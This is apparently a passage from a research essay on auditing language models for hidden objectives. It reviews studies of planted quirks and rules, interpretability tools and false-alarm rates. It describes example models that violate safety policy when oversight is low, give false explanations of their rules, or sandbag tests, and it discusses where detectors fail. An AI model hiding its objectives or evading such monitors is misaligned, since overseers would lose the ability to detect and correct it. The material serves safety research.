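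This makes many detection results harder to interpret. Recognising that "competitive programming" fits a known answer is easier than working out the answer from that phrase, so a probe's accuracy, or the share of an oracle's descriptions that are relevant, can overstate how often an overseer would reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may shrink with better agents, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is not an especially capable model.

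### Habits, rules and objectives

Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are habits rather than objectives. A model can become more excitable as a conversation continues, or invent citations about AI safety, without pursuing a goal. The model that comes closest to having an objective is probably the one trained to want users to become emotionally attached to it. But the auditing agent can succeed by describing how this model steers conversations, without learning how the model chooses what to write.

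A better test would check whether the model tries other ways to achieve the objective when its usual one is blocked. Suppose the model usually builds attachment by asking about the user's feelings, and a system prompt forbids such questions. A model with the objective should look for another way to build attachment, rather than just stop as a model with only the habit should. The Red Team would need to run this test before the game to establish what it had planted.

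In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted something closer to a criterion for choosing actions. Each of their 720 small language models receives ten facts and makes a yes-or-no decision using a rule that depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might violate a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and a risk estimate is above 70. A third of the models explain their rule truthfully, a third were not trained to explain it, and a third confidently cite facts the rule doesn't use.

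The auditor sees ten of a model's decisions and one tool's output for those cases, then predicts the model's decisions in 90 other cases. When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, the best tools, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

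Zhong and colleagues found that the less successful tools mostly reflected the facts in the prompt and their values, whether or not the model used them. The maze poses the same problem, since a tool could reflect the gem's presence even though the agent ignores it.

They also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The auditor has to predict the model's decision $Y$ in a new case $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

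$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The quantity $I$ is the information the tool provides about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the explanation reveals the rule completely, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If the tool adds 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it raises the best possible accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

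This gives researchers another way to do what Colognese's judge does. They can give every auditor the same behavioural evidence and measure what the tool adds. A result without that comparison may show only that the objective was easy to find by questioning the model.

The rules in *Pando* are still simpler than objectives. They determine when a model says yes, but they don't specify an outcome that the model could reach in several ways. Marks and colleagues' model is a better test in this respect, because its objective has to explain behaviour that its training didn't demonstrate.

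### How realistic planted objectives are

A planted objective may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces. For this reason, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training model organisms.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the training method affects detection. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. The models still differed widely in how easily an auditor could identify the quirk from their activations, and the training method that made one quirk easiest to identify often didn't do the same for another.

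One of the seven methods built the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Auditors using activation oracles identified the quirk in these new models 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the originals. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

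The best results generally required comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. An overseer may not have such a version if the model's objective developed gradually during training.

Damage to a model's general abilities can also make detection look harder than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that does less of this damage. On a test of general conversation, the original models' score was 85.7% of the base model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the base model's. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in *Pando* may be partly due to how the models were trained.

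The more realistic models were harder to read in one of these studies and easier in the other, but the studies made models realistic in different ways. Szablewski and colleagues changed how the quirk entered the model, while Wang and colleagues mainly compared models by how well they had kept their other abilities. Both used small models, and neither studied an objective that a model had acquired without anyone planting it. The safest inference is that a tool's success rate on one kind of model organism is weak evidence of its success rate on another.

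Another approach is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary language models and run experiments to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function with inputs named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

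The researchers then gave a second agent the original conversation and asked whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour's rate had changed by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed by at most 15. None of the three tools tested, activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, improved the agent's predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

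The auditor was an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers got similar results with agents from two other companies, so a weak auditor doesn't explain this result. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never included the claim that the first caused the second. For the changes that did affect behaviour, the output of natural language autoencoders included this claim only 0.6% of the time.

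This is the strongest evidence so far that success in auditing games may not carry over to ordinary models, though it doesn't directly concern objectives. The mistake about "max" and "min" is a local error, and a tool that can't explain it might still detect a goal that affects many of a model's choices. Karvonen and colleagues also let the agents only read activations, not edit anything, because an agent that could make edits might simply run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. An overseer wouldn't have this restriction and could test a candidate objective by changing it.

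### Whether evidence from inside a model would persuade anyone

Colognese assumes that an overseer who finds a bad objective will act on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* disputes this. Suppose an interpretability method indicates that an AI's action would have terrible consequences and that the AI intends them, but people can't see how the action would cause them, even after someone explains it. The post argues that this evidence probably wouldn't convince the people who would have to agree to a costly response, such as withdrawing the AI from use. It makes the same prediction about a probe for deception that activates at suspicious moments, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support.

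Redwood Research still sees uses for such methods. They could lead researchers to a situation where the AI does something anyone can recognise as bad. They could also provide evidence that a suspicious action was, for example, sabotage rather than a mistake. Staff who did trust the methods could take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance to responding to certain findings. Redwood Research also accepts that a reading of an AI's reasoning might be convincing if it looked malign and predicted the AI's behaviour well.

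That last concession applies more to objectives than to many other internal findings, because an objective implies predictions about what an agent will do in new situations. If an overseer concludes from the mouse's activations that its objective is to reach the top-right corner, anyone can check this by moving the cheese. But if the objective would show only in situations too dangerous to stage, the overseer could test only milder predictions.

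One reader of the post took it as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their findings more clearly. Better explanations would help, but people also act on tests they don't understand. Most patients trust blood tests without knowing how they work, because the tests have been right about other people. Auditing games could give a detector a similar track record. Another concern raised in the same discussion is that a readout can become less reliable if developers optimise a model against it.

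To be persuasive, a record has to include false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 models has a dangerous objective, and a detector identifies 90% of those but also raises an alarm for 5% of harmless models. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

A company could reasonably hesitate to withdraw a valuable model on that evidence. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of harmless models, the probability would be about 0.90.

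AuditBench can't provide these figures. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, and their auditor gave each a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur, but two models are too few to estimate a rate of false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows that false alarms are a real risk. One way to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, is to see whether a model's score rises after efforts to draw out its full ability. Such efforts sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. A game that tests whether people should act on a detected objective would need many models with nothing planted in them, and auditors who didn't know how many there were.
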